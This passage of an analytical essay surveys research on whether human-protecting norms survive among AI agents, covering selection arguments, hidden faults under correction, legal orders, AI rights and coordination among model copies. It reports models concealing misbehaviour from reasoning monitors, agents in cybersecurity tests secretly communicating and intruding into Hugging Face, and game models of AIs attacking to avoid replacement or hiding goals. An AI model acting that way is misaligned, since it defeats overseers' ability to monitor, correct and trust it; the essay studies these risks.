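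Kelters doubts that institutions could provide this protection for long, because selection acts on them too. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks people's everyday involvement in conventional institutions limits how badly they are treated by them. A regulator run mostly by AI and funded by AI companies would lack that limit, and might have to compete with people for resources.

### When serving people works as insurance

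*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of rewards and describes several ways they could fail. In its model, copies of an AI system share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. People then choose which copies to restore. If they favour copies that have served them, serving people works like insurance, and it can spread even though it slows growth in normal times.

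They call the share of copies that serve people the aligned share. If people provide only repairs and no other rewards, the share that grows fastest in the long run is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and 100% if it is above 1. Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and *c* is the fraction of its resources that a copy spends on serving people. The letter *s* is the accuracy with which people direct repairs to the right copies, and has to be above one half. Finally, *a* is the AI's capacity to repair itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to repair it.

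With a failure chance of 2%, a cost of 5% and no self-repair, 40% of copies serve people at perfect accuracy, 7% do at 80% accuracy, and none do below about 78%. Even with perfect accuracy, no copies serve people once the AI can repair itself about 41% as well as people can.

General gratitude towards AI would achieve nothing in this model, because if people became richer and restored every system more generously, the systems that had never helped them would gain just as much. People would have to check which systems served them, and Lo and Zhao point out that checking takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits. People may therefore leave it to others, just as each board in Critch's scenario hopes that other companies will slow down.

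People have some protection if AI systems cannot recover from failures without them. Harming people then also weakens the AI, and in the model this keeps the human population from falling to zero. The protection disappears if AI can grow fast enough without human help.

It is uncertain how quickly norms would decay. Lo and Zhao calculate that if people restored all copies equally, a type that always spends 5% of its resources on people would shrink to about 8% of its initial size relative to a type that spends nothing. This would take 50 AI generations, or about one human generation. But in three simulations where people still favoured helpful copies somewhat, the median time to approach the long-run share ranged from 12 to 45 human generations. Nobody has good estimates of the model's inputs, and Lo and Zhao present its thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

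### The argument that evolution makes AI selfish

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made a similar argument before Kelters. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) summarizes these conditions: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three if developers make different systems and copy the successful ones.

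Hendrycks argues that evolution usually produces selfish behaviour. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable, so it will generally do better and more companies will copy it. He expects the most successful agents to deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off.

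Such agents would have hostile intent in the sense used here, so Hendrycks's story leads towards takeover. Kelters's prediction about the agents is milder, since they only have to stop looking after people, as the purchasing agents in the game ignore the auditor. He also ties norms that benefit people to people's power to reward and threaten, which gives a reason why the danger grows as AI spreads.

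A common criticism is that Hendrycks's argument conflates two meanings of "selfish". Behaviour is selfish in the evolutionary sense if it helps the individual leave more copies of itself, whereas an individual is selfish in the everyday sense if it cares only about itself. A mother who gets up at night to feed her baby helps spread her own genes, but she may be thinking only of the baby. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that genes for gentleness spread among dogs because people bred from gentle ones, so "selfish" genes produced friendly animals. In the same way, if people copy the AI systems that treat them best, systems that care about people could spread widely.

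This is a good reply to Hendrycks but a weaker one to Kelters, who accepts that rewards can preserve real kindness. The example of dogs even supports his argument. Dogs stay gentle because people control which ones breed, and he worries that people will lose that kind of control over AI.

### Do developers' choices count as natural selection?

The weakest step in the argument is the first one, because AI systems don't evolve as wild animals do. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that domesticated animals do too. OpenAI's engineers decided to build and release GPT-5, which was not the offspring of a GPT-4 that had competed in the wild. Engineers can also borrow a feature from a rival's system or redesign a model from scratch, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes passed from parent to offspring.

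DNA picks up occasional errors when it is copied, but a company can copy a model's weights exactly, so a norm in the model won't fade just because the company makes a million copies. Models that already differ can still compete, though, and if a model that neglects people earns more, its copies can replace those of a model that treats people better.

Whether norms that benefit humans survive therefore depends heavily on what developers and their customers select for. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became safer despite fierce competition because passengers wanted safe flights and governments enforced standards. The Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the costly settlements that followed helped bankrupt the airline.

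Rewards and threats work in aviation, but they depend on passengers knowing when a plane has crashed and being able to buy their next ticket elsewhere. A buyer choosing a purchasing agent has no similar reason to care whether an outside auditor can read the agent's messages. Domestication mainly protects the people who choose, and people will make fewer of those choices as AI systems take over more of the buying.

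Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems would become dangerous if they went "feral", meaning that they copied themselves and competed for resources without human supervision. They think even self-improving systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. That is plausible, but such planning would protect people only if the systems still cared about them.

### Correction that leaves hidden faults

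Developers could test their systems and fix or discard any that had lost a norm. Boudry and Friederich say they know of no convincing reason why selfishness should build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, suggest a possible reason. Each round of correction removes faults that developers can detect, so a growing share of the remaining faults are ones they can't detect.

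Suppose 5% of sound agents develop a fault between one round of testing and the next. The tests catch nine in ten of these faults, and developers replace the agents they catch with sound ones. The remaining faults go undetected, so 0.5% of sound agents acquire a hidden fault each round. After 10 rounds, about 5% of agents have a hidden fault. After 100 rounds, 39% do, though each round of testing finds no more faults than the last. If developers also add a new test every ten rounds, and each new test catches half of the hidden faults, the share of faulty agents stays below 10%. Keeping the agents safe therefore depends on continuing to find new tests that catch faults all the earlier ones missed.

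Clymer and colleagues ran a richer simulation of 10,000 agents, which differed in how readily they drifted and how easily developers could detect their drift. Drift was surprisingly slow. The decline slowed over time because correction removed the agents that drifted fastest. When the simulation started with fewer agents that rarely drifted, more hidden faults accumulated before the decline slowed.

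Their experiments with real models were inconclusive. Llama 70B showed little drift after further training, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so. They also point out that faults have to stay hidden to survive, and hidden faults might be as rare and specific as good behaviour is. They guess that the drift hypothesis will prove either wrong or harmless in practice.

Better evidence supports the idea that correction can teach a system to hide its faults. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised models for misbehaviour visible in the models' written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

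Lo and Zhao's model shows how a harsh penalty can have a similar effect on a whole population, even without deliberate deception. The model compares four types of system. The first gives up 10% of its growth to serve people. The second ignores people. The third also ignores them but gives up 15% of its growth to appear to serve them, and the fourth gives up 20% to escape human control. Inspectors misjudge one in ten of the first two types, and any system they judge to be ignoring people loses part of its growth.

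If that penalty is 10%, systems that openly ignore people still grow fastest. If it is 30%, systems that serve people do. If it is 90%, impostors grow fastest, because inspectors mistakenly punish some honest systems, and a penalty that large makes honesty a greater disadvantage than pretending. With these numbers, honest systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. More accurate inspection would widen that range.

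Developers' choices are therefore a defence against faults they can recognise, and Hendrycks underrates this defence by drawing an analogy with wild animals. It is weaker against the kind of harm Kelters has in mind. A bank would probably notice an agent that stole from its customers, but an agent that gradually put less effort into explaining fees to them could pass every test the bank thought to run.

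### Whether less AI is the answer

Kelters concludes that every tolerable, sustainable future requires people to curtail AI. He thinks the decay is a predictable result of too much AI, and that nobody can say in usable terms how much is too much. He therefore recommends the rule "the less AI the better!"

The delay in the table is a good reason for caution, but the threshold can change. In the example, it equals the cost of serving people divided by the reward, so doubling the reward to 20 lowers it from 20% of deals to 10%, and cutting the cost to 0.5 instead lowers it to 5%. Christiano's point that companies could look after people cheaply also matters, because a norm that cost only 0.01 per deal would take 300 time units to fall from 90% to 31%, even if people could no longer reward anyone. Lo and Zhao therefore recommend building institutions that can evaluate AI systems and direct resources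 to the helpful ones while people still control which systems spread.

Governments could also track people's power to reward agents directly, for example by counting the transactions in which a person pays, checks the result or can cancel. This would give an earlier warning than tracking agents' behaviour, though it wouldn't reveal the exact limit.

Governments would have to act together to limit AI because of competition. If Kelters is right that institutions run by AI will stop serving people, those institutions are unlikely to enforce such limits. His advice makes most sense early, while the institutions that must carry it out still depend on people.

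## One legal order for humans and AI agents

AI agents can keep following a norm that benefits people, even after people lose the power to reward them for it, if breaking the norm makes an agent harder for other agents to deal with. Property law might be such a norm. Agents that trade with one another need to know that what they buy will stay theirs. If people hold their property under the same rules, an agent that robs a person weakens rules that it also depends on. On this view, people would be safest if they and AI agents shared one legal system, whatever the agents valued.

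### A country to retire to

The economist Robin Hanson makes this case in *Prefer Law To Values*, a reply to experts who thought it very important that future robots have the right values. He argues that people who had to emigrate would look for a country where they could prosper without fearing theft or violence, and that few would choose one by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson compares people in a world of far more capable machines to retirees, who have few skills to sell and mainly need neighbours who respect their property. If the machines use "the same law to keep the peace among themselves", he expects even a modest income in such a rich world would pay for a comfortable life.

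*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that AI systems that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better than systems that only traded with them. That is true, but Hanson's proposal is meant to work even if developers fail to build such systems. Hanson himself raises a more serious difficulty in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, which concerns software copies of human minds. Everyone outside a small group can always agree to rob it, as younger people could rob retirees today. Younger people have a reason not to, because they expect to grow old, but AI agents lack that reason because they don't expect to become human.

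### Why indifferent agents might protect people

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* supplies the game-theoretic model that Hanson's argument depends on. In the model, there are many agents, and none is stronger than all the others combined. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law prevents this by having everyone commit to siding with whoever is being robbed, so a would-be robber would face all the others.

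This arrangement can be stable even if nobody is kind. A plot to rob a minority needs support from members who together hold most of the power, and each attempt to recruit someone risks exposure and punishment. A successful robbery also leaves a smaller group with a precedent for robbing minorities, and any of its members could be the next victim.

An example with invented numbers shows how the risk of setting a precedent could deter AI agents from robbing people. Suppose nine equally strong groups of AI agents each own property worth 100, and each group would gain 1 if they seized everything people own. If the groups later turn on one of their own, the victim loses 100. The fighting destroys half of that, and the other eight groups share the remaining 50, getting 6.25 each. If every group is equally likely to be the victim, each loses about 5.6 on average from this second robbery. Robbing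 people therefore leaves each group worse off on average if it raises the chance of a second robbery by more than about 18 percentage points. If people owned five times as much, the threshold would be 90 points, so the precedent protects people best when they own little.

A clear line between humans and AI weakens both protections. Agents could expect other agents to take their side, which makes plotting safer, and they could see the treatment of people as a special case that doesn't predict how agents will treat each other. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore recommends blurring the line with a wide variety of machines and human-machine combinations, along with trade and friendship across it. It warns strongly against separate laws for humans and AI. A small number of very powerful agents would also be dangerous, because three agents can agree on a robbery more easily than three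 million can. Millions of copies of one model might agree nearly as easily as three agents.

Legal systems have often protected insiders while allowing the ruin of a marked group. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, citing the historian Pieter Emmer. In 1497, the Portuguese crown forced the country's Jews to become Christians. Many of their descendants, known as New Christians, were merchants, and the Inquisition pursued those it suspected of practising Judaism in secret. It took all its victims' assets and used them to find more victims. Other merchants suffered too. Lenders could not recover money from debtors the Inquisition had imprisoned, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. According to Emmer, the king and the nobility could do little to stop it.

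Robbing a minority damaged the rules that everyone else relied on, as the precedent argument would lead us to expect. The minority was not saved, because the people harmed by this damage could not restrain the institution that profited. The New Christian merchants were also far more useful to their neighbours than people would be in Hanson's retirement scenario.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

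Current law draws a clear line between people and AI. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, explain that an AI system is its owner's property and has no legal rights or duties. The owner may copy, change or delete it, and the system cannot enforce a contract or keep what it earns. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that recent laws in California and New York refer to AI models doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them. These laws regulate the companies that develop AI and don't make the models legal persons. An agent can go to court only through a human, and websites such as Rent-A-Human already let agents hire people.

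Salib and Goldstein argue that this arrangement encourages conflict. They consider AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners'. An owner has good reason to replace such a system, and a system that expects to be replaced has good reason to attack first. In their model, each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The table shows the payoffs, with the humans' listed first.

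| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and AI systems each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably fix this, because honouring it would cost people money, so AI systems would doubt that people would keep it in force.

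Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Corporations, which also aren't human, already have these rights. An AI system could then develop a vaccine, for instance, in return for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every deal, so after 1,667 deals each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. AI systems with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter them from breaking the law.

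The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of deals required, but with enough discounting, no number of deals is enough. If each side values the next deal at *δ* times the present one, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. If *δ* is 0.999, the whole series is worth 3,000. A 0.1% chance after each deal that trade will end for good has the same effect as a *δ* of 0.999. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the problem is general, because AI systems that expect to stop needing people have less reason to keep the peace now.

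Even when trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If trade is worth 10,000 in the long run, a side should trade only if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the other will too. If trade is worth 6,000, that chance has to be above one half. Law can help by giving both sides a reason to expect peace, and Salib and Goldstein think it could do so even if courts couldn't restrain either side.

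Salib and Goldstein's evidence from human conflicts is encouraging but limited to cases where both sides had something to offer. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and a review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would fail if people had nothing of value to offer AI systems, but they think comparative advantage may delay this for much longer than many expect. Even if AI systems are better than people at everything, they may gain by concentrating on their most valuable work and paying people to do the rest. However, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the pay will cover a person's food. If running another copy of an AI system costs less than feeding a worker, the system has no reason to hire the worker.

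### Which parts of the law agents need

Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) adds that legal rights could let AI systems be honest about their goals. Suppose an AI system's only goal is to make paperclips. If its owner would delete it for having that goal, it has to hide the goal. If it could own property, it could openly earn money and buy paperclips. Barnett would combine such rights with controls on AI, and he doesn't claim that they would make every possible system peaceful.

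A commenter replied that some AI systems would gain by secretly breaking the law, whatever limits it set. AI systems don't get sick, so one might benefit from starting a pandemic if it thought it could avoid being caught. Barnett answered that people have conflicting interests too, yet mostly live in peace because their institutions reward cooperation.

The pandemic example points to a weakness in the shared-law argument that remains even if every agent obeys the law. Agents and people both need rules on contracts and property, so agents have reason to defend them. But agents don't need rules on clean air, food safety or infectious disease. Once agents do most of the business, people may have to defend these rules without much help. People could keep legal title to all their property while the air became unfit to breathe, much as in the Production Web.

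### When agents write and apply the law

Hanson's retirees also need the law to stay usable. Kolt expects agents to write, interpret and enforce the law, as well as obey it, break it and use it to make deals. Some of this has begun. In 2023, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft national legislation, and some US federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions.

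An AI-written law on water meters that councillors can read does little harm. Kolt worries about AI systems producing law faster than people can follow it. Rules might change before people have learned them, judgments might rest on reasoning that no person understands, and standards of care might require precautions that only a machine can take.

AI agents could displace people lawfully. Suppose most contract disputes are between agents, and a court cuts the time for replies from 30 days to 30 minutes. The rule applies equally to everyone, and nearly all of the court's users benefit, but a person without an agent now loses by default. After enough changes like this, people would have the same legal rights as before but could not use them without an agent.

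Giving 30 days to any party that cannot reply in 30 minutes might be a better remedy than giving more time only to humans. A humans-only rule would write the line between humans and AI into the law, and according to the precedent argument, the law should avoid this. The broader rule would also benefit older and smaller AI systems, so their owners would have a reason to defend it.

Agents that make law could also loosen the rules that apply to them. Kolt gives the example of an agent that writes lenient cryptocurrency regulations because strict ones would obstruct its own transactions. An agent doesn't have to scheme to get such an opportunity. Anthropic, for example, credits several Claude models with helping to write the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour, often by supplying first drafts. An agent that judges cases under a law might also run on the same model as the agent that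 drafted it, and would then be unlikely to notice the drafter's mistakes.

Enforcement would also change, because agents could detect nearly all minor offences, whereas human officials miss most of them. Kolt points out that this would make civil disobedience almost impossible. People who wanted to challenge a law might face penalties before a court had heard their case.

Kolt thinks giving AI systems legal rights could make matters worse. After the law recognised corporations, some became powerful enough to shape the law, at times for antisocial ends. Salib and Goldstein think political rights for AI systems are probably unnecessary. But denying AI systems the vote would be a weak safeguard, since corporations can't vote and still influence legislation. AI's broader effect on institutions is also disputed, and Kolt cites both Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey's *How AI Destroys Institutions*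 and a response to it by Andrew Perlman.

### A rule that nobody enacted

Agents can also change people's legal position without anyone changing the law. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe how this might happen in a welfare system where citizens and government offices all use agents:

1. A citizen's agent applies for a benefit, and an office's agent estimates the risk of fraud. It may not use ethnicity, but it uses facts such as the applicant's postcode that are correlated with it.
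2. The office passes the label "high risk" to other offices, without the data or the method behind it.
3. Their agents treat the label as a fact about the person. They rely on similar data and scoring methods, so they tend to reach the same conclusion, and each takes the others' agreement as confirmation.
4. Busy human supervisors learn to trust the agents. The citizen cannot find out where the label came from, because each decision refers to an earlier one.

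An example with invented numbers shows why the third step is so damaging. Suppose 2% of applicants are cheating, and a scoring system flags 80% of the cheats and 10% of the honest applicants. A flagged applicant then has a 14% chance of being a cheat. If three offices flag the same applicant, an official who assumes that their checks were independent would put the chance at 91%. But if the second and third offices only repeated the first one's result, the chance is still 14%.

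By this stage, an office that paid a flagged applicant without extra checks would look careless compared with the others. The offices have a norm of treating certain people as suspects, although no parliament or official chose it. Darius and colleagues call the result implicit social scoring.

They present this as a plausible future and know of no welfare system that uses such agents yet. Their main precedent is SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to detect welfare and tax fraud. People in neighbourhoods that it classed as high-risk were more likely to get a bad risk profile. Other agencies could receive the result, and the people concerned were not told. A court in The Hague ended its use in 2020. The people who sued could challenge one system and the law that authorised it, whereas a habit that had spread among the agents of twenty offices would be much harder to challenge.

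### What the design proposals leave to people

Kolt works on legal alignment, which tries to build agents that follow the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished between obeying the law to avoid punishment and accepting it as a standard for one's own conduct. Agents that accept the law in this way would be safer, because punishment may not work on systems that people can no longer switch off. Nobody knows how to build such agents reliably, though just telling an agent to obey the relevant law helps in some tests. Kolt suggests that governments could require documents like Claude's constitution to put legal compliance first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that such a mandatory section would be possible in principle. People would keep control of what that section said, but as Kolt recognises, telling agents to follow the law becomes circular if agents also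 write the law.

Legal duties also require someone to answer for a breach, which is difficult when agents can be copied or replaced in seconds. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield has proposed registering agents as part of a broader legal infrastructure for AI. A register could tie each agent to a person or company and let a government bar the agent from doing business, much as it can take an unsafe lorry off the road. People would then still decide which agents may take part in the economy. Törnberg also wants identifiable operators to be accountable for their agents, with records of what each agent did and which model it ran on.

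Törnberg would let agents decide how to pursue a goal, but people would set the goal, decide which risks are worth taking for it, and have to answer to everyone affected. Two of his seven principles for institutions made up of agents would help in the welfare scenario. One is independent judgment, which would require each office's agent to record its own assessment before seeing any other. The other is contestable authority, which would let people appeal to a body that doesn't share the biases of the body that made the decision.

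Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a still broader approach, full-stack alignment, which would align institutions as well as AI systems with what people value. A purchasing agent's company would have to change along with the agent. This addresses Kolt's circularity better than obedience to existing law does, because it gives people a standard for judging the law itself. It also requires people to agree on how to find out what they value, and to do so before agents have much influence over the answer.

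Written rules may not be enough if agents develop practices of their own. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They developed shared conventions and divided the work. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the system evaluating them.

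Törnberg therefore wants researchers to test institutions by placing matched populations of agents under different rules. The same method could test the precedent argument. Researchers could let agents trade under a shared property law, add a weak group they could rob, and vary how clearly that group is marked. If agents that robbed the weak group became more likely to rob one another, and stopped robbing the group once they learned this, Hanson's retirees would have some reason for confidence.

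## AI agents that reason their way to the same norms

The agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests developed their conventions while in contact with one another. Agents can also arrive at the same norm without exchanging messages, if each predicts what the others will conclude and acts on that prediction. Some writers hope that agents will reason their way to norms that protect people, but others doubt it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom questions whether human norms should always prevail.

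### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't talk. Suppose two friends agree to meet in Paris during the day tomorrow, but their phones and internet fail before they settle on a time and place. Each has to guess what the other will choose, knowing the other is guessing too. Andrew Critch, who wrote the Production Web story, uses this example in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) and expects most readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. The tower stands out, and each friend can expect the other to notice that, though it may not be the most convenient place. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point.

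A focal point can produce agreement on the first try, whereas agents in the naming game needed many rounds. But the focal point depends on who is guessing. One commenter on Critch's essay, who had lived most of their life in Paris, thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. The commenter then put the question to Google's Gemini, which chose the Eiffel Tower when asked in English and Notre-Dame when asked in French.

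AI agents may find different choices obvious than people do. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the aim was to pick the same option as someone else, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models favoured options that were central in some way, while people drew on a wider range of cues, including cultural ones. More reasoning didn't help, but telling the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level. Without such an instruction, agents could settle on practices that seem obvious to them but odd to people.

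### Why copies choose alike

Copies of one model can coordinate more easily than the friends in Paris. If two copies receive the same input and use no randomness, they give the same answer, even if neither thinks about the other. Most language models use some randomness, so their copies match often but not always. The chance of a match is the sum of the squared probabilities of each answer. For example, if a model picks one of two formats 90% of the time, two copies match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases.

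*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 16 models and 301 people. Each answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, while others would earn a reward for matching a partner or for differing from one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
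|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of the same model gave matching answers more often when matching was not the goal than people did when it was. The models also used focal points to coordinate. When they could name any positive number, 5.8% of their answers were the number 1, and this share rose to 78.8% when their answers had to match. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed the match rate by only about two percentage points, so this kind of coordination hardly depends on agents having information about their partners.

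Two purchasing agents that run on the same model could both choose the same machine-only format before they had any contact, and an investigator would find no plan or messages between them.

Working agents are less alike than the copies in this experiment, because they have different instructions and memories. When Ballestero and colleagues gave the models different human personas, the copies agreed less often. The experiment also used models from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the figures for different models suggest that much of the effect would remain in a market with several AI suppliers.

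### Likeness in place of an agreement

An agent loses nothing by matching others on a format. Similarity might also sustain a choice that each agent has a reason to abandon, such as a high price. In a version of the pricing example where the two shops set prices only once, each earns 10 if both choose the high price and 6 if both choose the low one. A shop that undercuts alone earns 16.

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes. Since one shop's choice can't change the other's, the low price is better. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also treats its choice as evidence of what the other shop will do. If the other shop uses an exact copy of the agent with the same information, the copy will almost certainly choose the same price. The realistic outcomes are then 10 each at the high price or 6 each at the low price, so the high price is better. Philosophers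 still disagree about which theory is right.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extend the evidential argument to agents that are alike but not identical. Let *b* be the chance that if one agent changes its plan, the other changes in the same way. If both plan to charge the high price, an agent that switches to the low one can expect 6*b* + 16(1 − *b*). Staying with the high price is at least as good when

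10 ≥ 16(1 − *b*) + 6*b*

which means *b* ≥ 0.6. This is the same condition that patient shops had to meet, with likeness in place of patience. Unlike patient shops, though, similar agents could keep prices high in a single round, with no retaliation for an economist to look for.

To see whether models reason this way, Kundu and colleagues had nine of them play a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the old GPT-4o almost always made the selfish choice. When given a similarity score, six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

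Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, and GPT-4o mixed its choices at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less often at higher scores, down to zero. Cooperation was also much harder to sustain in a game with more than two players. This would make it harder for similar agents to maintain a cartel, which would benefit customers.

The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the total benefit to both players. All of them considered their own payoff, and as the score rose, their reasoning more often included the argument that a similar player would reach the same conclusion. Agents can cooperate this way without any loyalty to each other, and it gives them no reason to consider outsiders. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models tended to give answers more favourable to evidential decision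 theory, so the effect could grow as models become more capable.

### Do models recognise themselves?

An agent needs some belief about its partner to reason this way, but the belief doesn't have to be true. The scores in the first experiment weren't based on any measurement, and Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that reflected only random noise.

The belief does not always encourage cooperation either. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models play 20 rounds of a game in which each player receives 10 points a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Four models played in pairs, and each was told either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced itself. Telling models they faced themselves raised average contributions in some cases and lowered them in others, by up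 to about 4 points. In the first version of the experiment, all four models contributed less when told this if both players were instructed to favour the common good, and more if both were instructed to maximise their own payoff.

Results changed again when the researchers reworded the instructions, and again when four real copies played together. In that setting, Claude Sonnet 4 agents told to favour the common good contributed up to 2.5 points more if they knew they were facing copies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) offers a steadier comparison across 16 models, most of which cooperated with copies of themselves at least as much as with other models.

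Models are bad at identifying a copy of themselves from its writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models texts written by those same ten and asked each model to name the author. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves. The models attributed at least 94% of the texts to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of them. Earlier evidence is more mixed, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one study in which some models did clearly better than chance.

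Poor recognition makes it harder for agents to favour their own kind deliberately, but it does little to stop them from acting alike. They may even overestimate how similar they are. When Kundu and colleagues let models read another model's reasoning and judge the similarity themselves, the models tended to report very high similarity, and they cooperated more consistently than when they used scores from a fixed formula.

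### A guessing game about right and wrong

Critch hopes that this kind of reasoning could lead agents to good norms. He imagines a game for beings from every sort of successful civilisation. Each must say whether some behaviour is good or bad, with little or no communication, and all of them know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. If "bad" would be the most common answer, he calls the behaviour cosmically Schelling-bad. He distinguishes this prediction about the players' answers from the claim that the behaviour is bad.

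His main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking resources from an agent without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls them. The argument has five steps:

1. The case against stealing is easy to make. Any group that makes plans needs to know which resources it will have, so most lasting civilisations would develop some norm against theft.
2. The case for stealing is hard to make. Where everyone openly approved of theft, each member would have to spend heavily on guarding what it had.
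3. Very different minds could notice this contrast, because both points are short and general.
4. Players who want to match will expect the others to notice it too, which makes "bad" the focal answer.
5. "Bad" is therefore the most common answer.

The verdict applies only when all else is equal, so it allows for theft in an emergency. Critch thinks similar arguments show that it is bad for one civilisation to destroy another, and bad to permanently rule out humans or AI systems as partners. He also argues that agents have a selfish reason to act on such norms, because an agent that follows simple, widely recognised rules is easier to trust and will find more partners. If he is right, agents from rival developers could all arrive at norms that protect people, even if their developers never agreed on any.

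Critch doesn't claim that agents would obey these norms. He describes communities where everyone knew that the expected answer to a question about premarital sex was "bad", although most people were having it. This gap between knowing a norm and following it is a serious problem for the hope that such norms would protect people. A friend who guesses the right meeting place in Paris gets to meet the other friend, but an agent that correctly predicts the verdict on stealing gains nothing from leaving people's property alone unless other agents would treat it worse for taking it. Much of the protection then comes from the agents' interest in a shared legal order, and the guessing game mostly helps them agree on its rules.

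### Stealing from outsiders

A commenter objected that Critch's question combines two questions. The commenter argued that players who considered insiders and outsiders separately would more naturally agree that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. If so, AI agents that thought of one another as insiders could have a firm norm against theft that didn't protect people.

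Critch replied that stealing between groups is stealing at the next scale up. Groups also belong to a larger system, which can flourish through trade or perish through conflict, so the argument against theft applies there too. He calls norms that work this way at every level "scale-invariant". He conceded that if the players had to say which kind of theft was better, they might choose theft from outsiders.

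His reply works well for groups that can hurt or help one another, but less well for people who have little to trade and cannot fight back, since robbing them would not necessarily endanger the larger system. Another commenter similarly said that norms of coordination make obvious sense between parties whose power differs by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and wondered whether they would extend to grass.

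A third commenter suggested that the players would approve of exploiting beings that have no power. Critch answered that most beings would want a kind of insurance in case they became powerless themselves. Hanson's retirees lacked this protection because AI agents don't expect to become human. But if today's strongest agents expect next year's models to make them obsolete, they have some reason to support a norm of sparing the weak. That norm would help people only if agents put outdated machines and humans in the same category.

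The commenter Wei Dai doubted that the question of stealing would come up at all. He pointed out that people who work with coding agents constantly shut them down and reclaim their resources, and nobody thinks of this as theft. A civilisation of agents that all served one central intelligence might have no use for the concept. Critch replied that he had arrived at stealing through mathematical work on what separates any agent from its surroundings, not because it matters to humans. Even so, Dai's example shows that what counts as stealing depends on which boundaries a society recognises. Agents could agree that stealing is bad and still take people's savings if they regarded those savings as resources awaiting a better use.

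### Agreement without contact

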